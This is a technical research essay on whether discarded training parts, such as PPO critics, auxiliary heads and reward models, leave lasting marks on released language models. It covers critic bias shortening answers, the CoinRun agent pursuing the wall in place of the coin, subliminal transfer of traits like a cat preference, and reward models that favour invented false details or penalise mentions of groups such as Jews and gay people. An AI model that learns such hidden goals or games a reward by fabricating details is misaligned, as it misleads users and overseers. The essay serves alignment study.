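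The two results are compatible, because problems differ in difficulty far more than the possible next steps of one solution differ in quality. Suppose the standard deviation of true values is 0.4 between problems and 0.05 between alternative steps. A critic whose predictions reflected only the difficulty of each problem would explain 98% of the variance but rank the steps no better than chance. A developer who monitors explained variance could therefore miss the errors that matter most for assigning credit.

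Whether these errors could bias the policy depends on λ. Kazemnejad and colleagues tried values from 0.95 to 1 and chose λ = 1, with γ = 1. The critic's predictions were biased, as they say, but at λ = 1 this doesn't bias the average update. The harm in their PPO runs therefore came almost entirely from noise.

The noise hurt training. VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in 2.8 times fewer training steps with a 7-billion-parameter model and 9 times fewer with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then surpassed it. Not all of this gain comes from removing the critic's errors, because VinePPO also calculates the advantage differently. It uses the change in estimated value across one reasoning step, whereas PPO at λ = 1 subtracts the critic's prediction from the final reward. Even with a perfect critic, PPO's estimates would still have depended on chance in whatever the model generated after that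 step.

### A critic that shortened the answers

The best evidence that a critic's errors can change a policy's behaviour comes from a ByteDance paper, *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025). The team used PPO to train a model to solve problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which need long reasoning. They followed two common practices, setting λ to 0.95 and starting the critic as a copy of a reward model. Early in training, the model's answers became much shorter and its scores fell.

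The reward was an unlikely cause, since it came from a program that checked the final answer and had no evident bias toward short solutions. Yuan and colleagues therefore looked at the advantages and found that they were inflated for tokens near the beginning of an answer. They traced this to initializing the critic from a reward model. A reward model tends to give unfinished text a low score, whereas a critic should predict how well the answer will turn out once the policy finishes it.

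In their account, the policy came to favour early tokens and so wrote less. That explanation is incomplete, because a bonus that depended only on a token's position would go to every alternative token at that position and largely cancel out. The error formula suggests a more specific mechanism. The estimate for continuing uses many later predictions that may be wrong, while the estimate for stopping uses no later predictions.

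Suppose a half-finished solution has a 40% chance of success if the policy continues and no chance if it stops, and the critic predicts −0.1 for all unfinished text. At λ = 0.95, with hundreds of tokens to go, the final reward has almost no weight and the prediction never changes, so continuing has an advantage of about 0. Stopping earns a reward of 0, which is 0.1 above the critic's prediction, so its advantage is +0.1 and training favours stopping. At λ = 1, continuing has an average advantage of 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, so training favours continuing. These numbers are invented, but the experiment showed the same pattern.

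Yuan and colleagues first trained the critic on answers from a frozen policy until its predictions settled. They also used λ = 1 to compute the critic's training targets, while keeping 0.95 for the policy. With λ = 0.95 in the targets, the weight on the final reward shrinks by 5% with every token, to about 0.006 after 100 tokens. Far from the end of an answer, the critic therefore learns mostly from its own predictions for later tokens, so errors in the middle of a long answer could last a long time. With both repairs, the AIME score rose from 5.6 to 49.0.

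They also argue that developers can use any value function in the policy's update without adding bias, whatever λ is. Their derivation doesn't support this, because it removes only the prediction for the current state, and the predictions for later states stay in the formula whenever λ is below 1. Their repaired method still uses a λ below 1, so the critic's errors can still reach the policy, and the method works by reducing those errors.

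This case comes close to the strict definition of a lasting mark. The runs had the same reward but trained the critic differently, and they produced very different policies. But the change damaged the policy so badly that any developer would have discarded it. A milder bias of the same kind might shorten answers only slightly, and a developer could release the policy without noticing the bias.

*VAPO* (2025), a later ByteDance paper, adds a rule that adjusts λ to the length l of the answer:

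$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{\alpha l}$$

With α = 0.05, for example, a 400-token answer gets λ = 0.95 and an 8,000-token answer gets 0.9975. For the longer answer, the estimate covers roughly the next 400 tokens instead of 20, so a critic error has to persist over more tokens before it fully biases the update. With *VAPO*, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 60 on AIME 2024, compared with 5 under plain PPO, and beat the best earlier method without a critic by about ten points. *VAPO* also changed the clipping, the weighting of long answers and the sampling, so repairing the critic explains only part of the gain.

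### What better critics change

Two attempts from 2026 to build better critics help to show how much the ordinary ones cost.

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) first tested whether larger critics make smaller errors. They trained critics with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, using ten random seeds for each size. The errors were about the same at every size and varied widely between seeds. The researchers suspect that predicting success can take more sequential computation than a network can do in a single pass.

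The critic GenAC writes out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10. It picked the best of eight possible continuations 33.2% of the time, compared with 20.4% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. The critic also needed training on the particular policy it was judging. Even with a description of the policy, GPT-5 had a mean squared error of 0.129, compared with 0.051 for the trained critic.

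All this improved the policy only a little. The policy averaged 51.9 on six mathematics tests in a single run, while policies trained with an ordinary critic averaged 50.9 over three runs, the best of which reached 51.2. The ordinary critic had already been pretrained with the method Yuan and colleagues introduced, which may have removed its worst errors. Shan and colleagues argue that value estimates, even imperfect ones, resist reward hacking because they leave the training objective unchanged on average. This argument holds at λ = 1, the value they used, but not at lower values.

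Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found larger gains in *TPPO*. They first checked whether a PPO critic could tell when an answer was getting better or worse. At five checkpoints in training, they took eight answers to each of 64 problems, estimated the chance of success at nine places in every answer, and compared the changes with the critic's predictions. The critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. In one answer, a false claim that an equation had only one solution cut the chance of success by 99 percentage points, while the critic's prediction rose by almost 4.

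Their critic builds each prediction from the previous one. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{success})}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \text{failure})}.$$

If a solution has a 50% chance of success and its next token is twice as common in successful solutions as in failed ones, the odds of success become 2 to 1, or 67%. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token and converts their sum into a probability.

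| Study | λ for the policy | Test | Ordinary critic | Improved critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 0.95 | AIME | 5.6 | 49.0 |
| *VAPO* | Depends on length | AIME 2024 | 5 | 60 |
| Shan and colleagues | 1 | Six mathematics tests | 50.9 | 51.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 4B model | 1 | Seven mathematics tests | 34.6 | 41.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 8B model | 1 | Seven mathematics tests | 37.5 | 45.9 |

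It isn't clear why TPPO helps so much. When Wang and colleagues compared critics on a frozen policy, TPPO's critic got the direction of change right 52.7% of the time, only two points more than an ordinary critic with the same loss. Part of the benefit may come from keeping predictions between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the advantage is the reward minus the prediction, so an ordinary critic that outputs 1.2 makes a correct answer look worse than expected. Keeping predictions between 0 and 1 prevents this. Restricting an ordinary critic to that range did improve the policy, though TPPO still did better.

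Results also vary a good deal between laboratories. VAPO had a very large lead in ByteDance's own experiments, but in the comparison by Wang and colleagues it did worse than plain PPO with the 4-billion-parameter model and about equally well with the larger one.

### Weaker skills or different goals?

In most of this research, policies trained with poor critics learned less. With λ = 1, a critic's errors should in theory make learning noisier without consistently pushing the policy towards any particular habit, and the results fit. Wang and colleagues' ordinary PPO policies, trained with a poor critic, scored within about a point of policies trained with GRPO, which has no critic.

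Noise can still affect the finished model. Wang and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter model on scientific coding. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a test of programming, was 61.9% before training, 57.6% after PPO with an ordinary critic, and 73.1% after TPPO. Both runs used the same reward, so the PPO policy ended up worse at programming than the TPPO policy because of its critic. If the developer releases the PPO policy without further training, the weakness counts as a lasting mark. More training might have removed it, however, and it isn't evidence that the policy was pursuing something else.

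A poor critic may do the most harm when developers can run only one attempt per task, as in Yang and colleagues' terminal training. With one attempt per task, a policy built on Qwen3-4B averaged 54.0% in mathematics with an ordinary critic and 64.1% with TPPO.

The only clear change in behaviour is the shorter answers in the ByteDance experiment, where the researchers measured length and accuracy but not goals. None of these teams looked for changes in honesty, flattery or other traits that might matter for safety. They trained on tasks with checkable answers, where such traits seldom affect the score.

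A fairly simple, direct test would be to make a critic overrate whatever follows some harmless phrase, train one policy at λ = 0.95 and another at λ = 1, discard the critic, and count how often each policy uses the phrase. By the formula, the first policy should develop a habit of using it and the second should not, apart from small effects of clipping. The critic keeps learning during the run, so its bias may not last long enough to matter. The test would also show whether the habit survives after the critic has had time to correct itself.

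### The agent that ran past the wall

A critic can also learn the wrong rule without making errors during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

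The agent had learned with PPO, so the researchers could examine the critic separately from the actor, which chose the moves. They showed the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, some with a coin and some without. Its predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no detectable difference. In an analysis of which pixels affected the prediction, the end wall stood out at least as much as the coin.

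They then made the end wall passable. The actor ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, although in a typical run the critic's prediction was highest just before the wall and fell afterwards. If the actor had learned the same target as the critic, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to expect reward at the wall, and neither had learned to look for the coin.

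A likely reason is that the two networks had different tasks. The critic had to recognise when a reward was near, and the wall was a reliable sign of that. The actor only had to choose a move, and moving right nearly always worked. Each level ended when the agent touched the coin, so training never taught the actor to stop at a wall.

The experiment doesn't show a critic's error passing into a policy, though it is sometimes useful as a warning about critics. The coin and the wall were always together on the training levels, so a critic that relied on the wall could predict the reward correctly. Its predictions then had no error that could bias the actor's updates, even though Langosco and colleagues used λ = 0.95. The actor probably learned its own shortcut from the same ambiguous levels. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it.

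The result matters more for anyone who hopes to infer a policy's goals from its critic. In CoinRun, someone who examined only the critic would have concluded that the agent was heading for the wall, and been wrong every time the wall was passable. The critic and policy differed in this way even though they shared most of their layers. Even a perfectly accurate critic wouldn't reveal the policy's goals, because it predicts reward. If an agent ignores coins, an accurate critic will predict low reward, but that prediction doesn't show where the agent is going.

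None of the language-model studies above repeats this test. Shan and colleagues came closest when they tried their critics on unfamiliar problems, including science questions after training on mathematics. They compared the critics' predictions with the policy's true success rate, which shows how well a critic generalises but not whether it and the policy have learned different targets. A proper repeat would need training data in which two goals earn the same reward, for instance because the correct answer is always the most detailed one. The researchers would then separate the two goals and check which one the critic's predictions follow and which one the policy's answers follow.

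### When the agent still uses its critic

Steven Byrnes, Seth Herd and others who write about brain-like AI see an agent's goals as located in its critic. They have in mind an agent that imagines several plans, uses a critic to score where each would lead, and carries out the plan with the highest score. Its behaviour then depends on the critic at every decision. If the CoinRun agent had worked this way, it would have stopped at the wall, where the critic's predictions were highest.

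Some real systems resemble this. AlphaGo, the Go program that Kazemnejad and colleagues describe as a precedent for their method, used a value network during play to guide its search for the next move. An error in that network could change a move immediately, and replacing the network would change how the program played.

When a language model is released without its critic, the critic has no part in choosing the next token. It influenced the size and direction of past updates, but editing it after training would change nothing in the released policy. So Byrnes and Herd can be right about agents that plan with a critic, and CoinRun can still be a good guide to policies that developers release alone. The question is harder if a policy has learned to do something like a critic's job inside its own layers.

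### Value neurons inside language models

Some language models contain the kind of information a critic provides. In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe, a small separate network that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly. They then removed most of the probe's inputs and found that it predicted about as well with fewer than 1% of the neurons in a layer. They call these "value neurons".

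Before the model had written anything, the probe ranked a question the model would get right above one it would get wrong about 67% of the time on average, compared with 62% for a method that used only the question's length. By the end of an answer, the probe's figure was mostly above 80%.

The researchers also switched off the top 1% of value neurons in single layers of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Its accuracy on 500 mathematics problems dropped from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random neurons hardly affected it. Factual recall, which they tested in one layer, changed little. This suggests that the neurons matter for reasoning, but not necessarily that the model uses them to judge its chances of success. Some may have unusually large activations that many other computations depend on. Xu and colleagues mention this possibility and call their causal evidence preliminary.

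The finding also does not show that a critic left these neurons behind. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) trained the Qwen model used in the experiment with GRPO, which does not use a critic. Xu and colleagues compared it with a PPO-trained model from the same base model and found value neurons in overlapping positions more often than chance would predict. The simplest explanation is that both models inherited them from the base model, which had learned to predict text before any critic was involved. To test whether critics add anything, researchers could look for the same neurons in the base model and then check whether PPO changes them in ways that GRPO does not.

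## Can an output head that is removed before release leave anything behind?

Deleting an output head removes only the head's own weights. While the head was attached, its loss also changed the trunk, and the released model keeps those changes. The loss affects the trunk directly, not through rewards or advantages, so this would happen even if every score in training were correct.

Write θ for the trunk's weights, w for the main head's and u for the auxiliary head's. Developers train them together on a combined loss,

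$$L = L_{\text{main}}(\theta, w) + \lambda\, L_{\text{aux}}(\theta, u),$$

where λ sets how much the auxiliary task counts. With learning rate η, a step of gradient descent makes these updates:

$$\begin{aligned} w &\leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial w} \\ u &\leftarrow u - \eta\lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial u} \\ \theta &\leftarrow \theta - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{main}}}{\partial \theta} + \lambda\,\frac{\partial L_{\text{aux}}}{\partial \theta}\right) \end{aligned}$$

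Each loss updates only its own head and the shared trunk. Deleting the auxiliary head u at release therefore does not undo the changes its loss made to the trunk's weights θ.

For example, suppose a trunk has a single weight, θ = 1, and receives an input of 1. The main head has w = 1 and correctly outputs 1. The auxiliary head has u = 2, so it outputs 2, but its target is 0. Each loss is half the squared error, and λ and η are both 0.1. The main loss has a gradient of zero, but the auxiliary loss lowers θ to 0.96 in one training step. If the developers stop there and delete the auxiliary head, the model outputs 0.96 instead of 1.

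More training would fix this, because u can shrink to zero, which makes both outputs correct. *An Analytical Theory of Auxiliary Learning* (2026) studies a similar case, in which the main and auxiliary targets come from the same underlying network. Adding the auxiliary loss in that case changes how training approaches the best weights, but not which weights are best. A lasting difference is more likely if training stops early or the trunk is too small to serve both outputs well. It can also arise when many different trunk weights fit the main data equally well and some of them give a lower auxiliary loss.

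### Marks that developers want

Developers usually add auxiliary heads to change the trunk. In *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (2016), Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues gave a game-playing agent extra tasks, such as learning how to change the pixels in one part of the screen and predicting whether a reward was about to arrive. The agent never used these outputs to choose its moves, but in a set of three-dimensional maze games it learned about ten times as fast on average as an agent without the extra tasks.

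DeepSeek-V3, a large language model from 2024, provides a cleaner comparison. Its developers added a module that predicts the token after next from the trunk's internal state and the next token. To test it, they trained a model of about 229 billion parameters with and without the module, and removed the module before evaluation so that both versions had the same architecture. The version trained with the module scored 53.7 on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 44.5 for the version trained without it. It also scored higher on grade-school mathematics (74.0 compared with 72.3) but lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (66.6 compared with 67.5). Because the module was gone, these differences had to come from the remaining weights.

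The module's loss trained the main model's output layer as well as the trunk, because the module used that same layer to turn its internal state into token probabilities.

Like GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3 can keep its module for speed. It uses the module to guess a token ahead and then checks the guess, which made generation about 1.8 times as fast. Other recent methods discard the extra part. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) describes a method for training pretrained language models with a small reconstruction head, which is removed before the model is used. For Qwen3-4B, the head has 3.3 million parameters, or 0.08% of the model's size. The head's size is a poor guide to its possible influence, because its gradient can change every trainable weight beneath it.

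An auxiliary head can also harm the main task without making any unusual error. *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining* (2026) studies networks split into blocks, each trained with its own auxiliary head. With two blocks, training the auxiliary head to predict the next two tokens instead of one lowered the final loss slightly, by 0.011 nats at 125 million parameters and 0.005 at 400 million. With four blocks, this helped when only the first block's head predicted two tokens, but made the model worse when every auxiliary head did. The proposed explanation is that later blocks have few layers after them to recover the lost precision about the next token.

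Some researchers use a head to remove information from a trunk. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), a head learns to predict people's brain activity from a language model's internal state. The researchers reverse the sign of the head's gradient before it enters the trunk, so the trunk learns to make this prediction harder. A second head preserves the model's ability to predict text.

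None of these examples is a lasting mark in the strict sense, because the changes came from the training objective working as designed and not from a helper's error. But they show that training an auxiliary head can change the trunk, at full scale in DeepSeek's case. Gradients from a head trained on wrong targets would reach the trunk in the same way.

### A policy and a critic on one trunk

In game-playing agents, the policy and the critic often share a trunk. The critic's errors can then affect the policy even if the advantages are exactly right, because the critic's loss changes layers that the policy uses to choose actions.

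The two losses can conflict. Suppose the policy loss has gradient (1, 0) with respect to two of the trunk's weights, and the critic loss has gradient (−2, 1). The sum is (−1, 1), so gradient descent steps in the opposite direction, (1, −1). That step reduces the critic loss but increases the policy loss.

The balance between the critic's and the policy's gradients in the trunk also depends on the arbitrary scale of the rewards. The critic's gradient is its prediction error multiplied by the sensitivity of its prediction to the trunk's weights. If developers multiply all rewards by 10 and the critic's head adapts by growing tenfold, both factors grow tenfold and the gradient grows a hundredfold. The policy's gradient hardly changes, because most implementations of PPO rescale the advantages to a standard size. A weighting of the two losses that worked before could therefore let the critic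 dominate the trunk's training.

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020). They gave the critic its own network, but they didn't want to lose the benefit of sharing, since features that help to predict reward can also help to choose actions. So they attached a spare value head to the policy network and trained it only in separate phases, one after every 32 rounds of policy training. In those phases they minimised

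$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(V_{\text{spare}}(s) - V_{\text{target}}(s))^2\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi)\big].$$

Here s is a game state. The first term trains the trunk to represent what matters for reward, and the KL term keeps the policy's action probabilities close to what they were before the phase. On Procgen, a set of 16 procedurally generated games, the method matched PPO's performance with less experience.

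Training with the spare head changes the policy's internal features, and this change remains after the head is removed and affects what the policy learns next. Developers would have trouble finding the change by comparing behaviour before and after a training phase, because the policy acts almost as it did.

Language-model critics are usually separate networks, so their loss sends no gradient into the policy's weights. When developers save memory by putting both heads on one language model, the critic's loss can change the shared weights, which remain after the critic's head is removed.

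### Digits learned from three unused outputs

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), who introduced the term subliminal learning, showed in an experiment how much a trunk can absorb through outputs that seem unrelated to the main task. They used a small network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three more with no assigned meaning.

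1. The researchers make two copies of a randomly initialised network, a teacher and a student.
2. They train the teacher to classify digits. The loss uses only its ten digit outputs.
3. They feed images of random noise to both networks and train the student to match the teacher's three extra outputs. The student sees no digits or labels, and its digit outputs play no part in the loss.
4. They ignore the extra outputs and test the student's digit outputs on real digits.

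The student classified more than 50% of the digits correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds and got an average accuracy of 55%, with individual runs between 26% and 76%.

The teacher's extra outputs received no training of their own, but they shared a trunk with its digit outputs. Training the trunk to recognise digits therefore changed the extra outputs too, and these changes gave the student a signal.

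A network can also learn errors through an extra output head. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) trained teachers on scrambled labels, so that each digit had the name of another. Students trained to match only the extra outputs reproduced the scrambled labelling more often than chance, though they had never seen it. Deleting the head, which is useless for the main task, would not remove the error.

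Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, froze different parts of the student to check where the change takes place. They used a network with one hidden layer and 20 extra outputs.

| Student | Digit accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same start as the teacher, normal training | 75.2% |
| Same start, both heads frozen, only the trunk trains | 73.1% |
| Same start, trunk frozen, only the extra head trains | 8.4% |
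| Different random start, normal training | 9.5% |
| No training | 8.4% |

Nearly all of the effect survives when only the trunk can change, and none of it when the trunk is frozen.

### Why matching meaningless outputs teaches digits

Let Δ be the change that training made to the teacher's trunk, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the extra outputs with respect to the trunk's weights. If Δ is small and both networks started from the same weights, the teacher's extra outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step on half the squared difference moves the student's weights by

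$$\eta J^{\top} J \Delta.$$

The overlap between this step and the teacher's own change is

$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top} J \Delta\big) = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0.$$

So the student's first step never points away from the direction the teacher moved in training, and it points partly in that direction unless the teacher's training had no effect at all on the extra outputs. If the student and teacher start from different weights, the gap between their extra outputs mostly reflects the difference between two random networks, and there is no reason to expect closing it to move the student towards recognising digits.

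Madl used this overlap to predict a student's accuracy before training it, by measuring the angle between the student's first update and the teacher's change. Across 54 kinds of noise, the ranking by angle correlated at 0.95 with the ranking by final accuracy on digits. For noise with only fine detail, the predicted accuracy was 81.5% and the student reached 82.5%, although Madl had expected such noise to transfer little.

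Li and colleagues followed the same step through to the digit outputs. Call the weights of the digit head W_z and those of the extra head W_h, and let K measure how far a change to the trunk made on a noise image also affects its features for a digit image. If the teacher took one training step on that digit, the student's digit outputs z change by approximately

$$\Delta z \approx -\eta\,\eta_T\, M M^{\top}\, \nabla_z L_{\text{digit}}, \qquad M = W_z K W_h^{\top},$$

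where η_T is the teacher's learning rate. A matrix of the form MMᵀ can stretch or shrink a vector but can't turn it to point the opposite way. The change therefore tends to reduce the digit loss, although the student never computes that loss.

The formula also explains why the inputs matter. If noise images and digits rely on unrelated weights, K is zero and nothing transfers. Random noise covered more of the trunk than real digits did, and students trained on noise did better. The number of extra outputs limits how much each noise image can convey, and accuracy rose steeply when Li and colleagues increased that number from one to about ten. Different noise images can convey different things, so using more images can help make up for having few outputs. In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) reached about 83% accuracy with a single extra output and a very large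 supply of noise images.

Both derivations describe a single small step, while real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the gradient of the digit loss throughout training. The two agreed in direction on 78% of steps, but only slightly, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each update that agreed with the digit gradient, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, though the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This slight agreement, repeated over the whole run, therefore produced almost all of the effect.

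They also tested liminal training, a mitigation that had worked on small language models. It penalises the student for moving its outputs away from those of the starting model, with a penalty that is strongest at first and is then phased out. In the digit network it reduced the early agreement between the gradients, but the student caught up as the penalty faded and finished at 49%. Removing the harmful component did work, but it requires the gradient of the unwanted trait, which a developer can compute only if they already know what to look for.

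### How much the two networks must share

A student can learn from a teacher without having nearly identical weights. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random weights in its hidden layers but kept its heads the same as the teacher's, and it still learned digits if there were enough extra outputs. This worked even when the student was a convolutional network, a different architecture from the teacher's. New random weights in the digit head always reduced accuracy to chance, and new weights in the extra head nearly always prevented learning. These results are compatible with Li and colleagues' failed runs, in which the students started from different random weights, because those students differed from the teacher in their heads as well as their hidden layers.

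The student's digit head has to match the teacher's because the student never trains it. If the student's trunk learns to organise digits as the teacher's does, a head suited to a different arrangement can't use the result. Matching matters less in an ordinary run with an auxiliary head, where the main head trains along with the trunk and can adapt to it.

### From digits to language models

Li and colleagues tried something similar with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their teacher was a copy of the model with a system prompt about loving cats. They trained a student to match some of the teacher's 3,584 last-layer activation coordinates on sequences of numbers, which amounts to matching a fixed auxiliary head with one output per chosen coordinate. With 500 coordinates, the student named cats as its favourite animal about 88% of the time, close to the teacher's 90%. With two to five, it did so 50% to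 63% of the time, compared with about 3% for a model without the bias. But the model's normal output layer also reads these coordinates, so the test doesn't separate the auxiliary outputs from the main one as the digit experiment does.

Madl attached a frozen head with random weights to a pretrained language model. A teacher model had learned to overuse one harmless word, and a student model was trained only to match the teacher's outputs from the random head. With all 16 random heads Madl tried, a student built on the teacher's base model picked up the preference more than one built on a different base model. The effect was small. The word's probability reached 0.048 with the same base model and 0.016 with the other, compared with 0.53 when the student learned through the ordinary vocabulary outputs.

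The explanation for digits may not carry over fully to language models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that when language models pick up a preference from number sequences, most of the effect comes from a single direction added to their activations. To test whether this also explains the digit experiment, they let the student change only its bias terms, which add a constant to each unit, and its accuracy stayed near 10%. A result in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) does fit both settings. Adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the transfer of animal preferences 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama, which suggests that arbitrary structure shared by teacher and student helps to carry the trait.

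Language models can also pass on traits through their ordinary outputs, without an auxiliary head. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that animal preferences passed even between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, though the effect was usually much weaker in the tests with number sequences.

No published study appears to show a harmful trait entering a deployed language model through a head that its developers then discarded. In the experiments that come closest, a student copies a teacher that already has the trait. In production models, heads that predict extra tokens learn from real text, so there is no teacher whose trait they could copy unless a model wrote that text.

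Researchers could test for the effect with a harmless phrase. They could train two copies of a language model on the same text, each with an extra layer that predicts the token after next, and alter that layer's targets in one copy so that the phrase appears too often. They would then remove the layer from both copies and count how often each writes the phrase. If the layer shared the main model's output weights, as in DeepSeek-V3, the effect could be stored in those weights and not in the trunk, so they would need to repeat the test with a separate output layer.

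## Can auditing the reward model reveal what the policy will do?

Reward models have the best-documented effects on policies of all the networks that developers discard. They are also fairly easy to audit. A reward model turns any text into a number, so an auditor can score answers that no policy has written yet, before reinforcement learning begins. Researchers have found many errors this way, but they have rarely checked which of these errors a policy later learns.

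### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer (about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma 2). This audit covers every one-token answer, including strange answers that a model scores highly and that an audit of sampled answers could miss.

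A small Gemma-based reward model gave some of its highest scores to forms of "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest scores went to words such as "killers" and "massacres", but "blacks" scored −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31. The reward models systematically undervalued references to several groups, including Jews and gay people, and Christian and colleagues suspect this is a side effect of training for harmlessness. If people mark hateful answers as worse, and hateful answers tend to name the group being attacked, a reward model can lower its loss by penalising the name.

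A policy would rarely answer this question with the name of a group, so that low score does little harm. The penalty matters more if it also applies inside ordinary sentences, because training could then teach a policy to avoid mentioning these groups. The researchers found similar patterns in longer answers they built by automated search, which makes a wider effect more plausible but doesn't show what a trained policy would write.

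### Preferences inherited from the base model

Some of a reward model's preferences don't come from human comparisons. When one developer trained two reward models on the same comparisons, the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to forms of "Love" and the one built on Llama to forms of "Freedom".

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference in ten reward models, using 54 versions of the question and lists of words that psychologists associate with agency (such as "success") or communion (such as "friends"). Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. On average, the ten top-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

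The base models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. To see whether preference data removes the difference, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during about the first third of training. The Llama and Gemma models became close with roughly 100,000 comparisons or more, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both after that many. Another developer's Llama and Gemma reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training also preserved the base model's ability to write text.

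If the reference policy and the reward model share a base model, such a preference can count twice, once through each. Suppose a Llama-based reference policy is twice as likely to answer "Freedom" as "Love", and a Llama-based reward model scores "Freedom" 0.1 higher. With β = 0.1, the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the 2:1 ratio by e, raising it to about 5.4:1. Christian and colleagues expect policies to pick up these preferences, but their training experiments were on reward models.

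### Searching for biases automatically

With the one-word method, an auditor has to decide which question to ask. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, let language models look for the problems instead:

1. Several open models answer prompts on a topic, and the reward model scores the answers. A language model then suggests features that might explain the high scores.
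2. Another language model rewrites answers to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible.
3. The researchers measure how much the feature changes the score, and how often a judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version that has it.
4. They keep the features that the reward model favours most and the judge favours least, ask a language model for variations on them, and repeat the process.

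For a feature A, the strength of the bias is the average difference in score between the two versions:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y_{\text{with }A}) - r(x, y_{\text{without }A})\big]$$

A feature counts as a bias if R(A) is positive and the judge prefers the version with the feature less than half the time.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a leading open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. The search produced 17 candidates on 7 of 20 topics, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. The oddest was a preference for three spaces between words in answers about political opinions. The search found it by chance, after a typing error in one sampled answer led the language model to try misspellings, then repeated words, and then extra spaces, which raised the score. When users asked about events that never happened, answers with specific false details added scored 2.52 points higher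 on average, but the judge preferred them only 15.6% of the time.

On the Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 2.52 means that an answer with invented details has about a 93% chance of beating an otherwise equal answer. But a policy is much more likely to learn to invent details than to add extra spaces. Language models often invent details but hardly ever put three spaces between words, so reinforcement learning has many more chances to reward the invented details. Wang and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a policy may never learn some of the biases they found. To predict what a policy will learn, an auditor needs to know how often the policy's answers have a feature as well as how much the reward model overrates it.

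The search can also miss biases. When the researchers planted known biases in a reward model, the first step found them most reliably if some of the sampled answers had the feature and others didn't.

### Turning a reward model into a rubric

OpenAI has developed a method for describing a reward model's preferences as a whole. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, call it ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization. A language model writes a rubric, and a second model, which doesn't change, uses it to judge pairs of answers. Reinforcement learning then trains the rubric writer to bring the judge's preferences closer to the reward model's:

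$$\min_{\text{rubric}}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{RM}}(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{judge}}(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x, \text{rubric})\big)\Big]$$

The resulting rubric is a readable approximation of the reward model.

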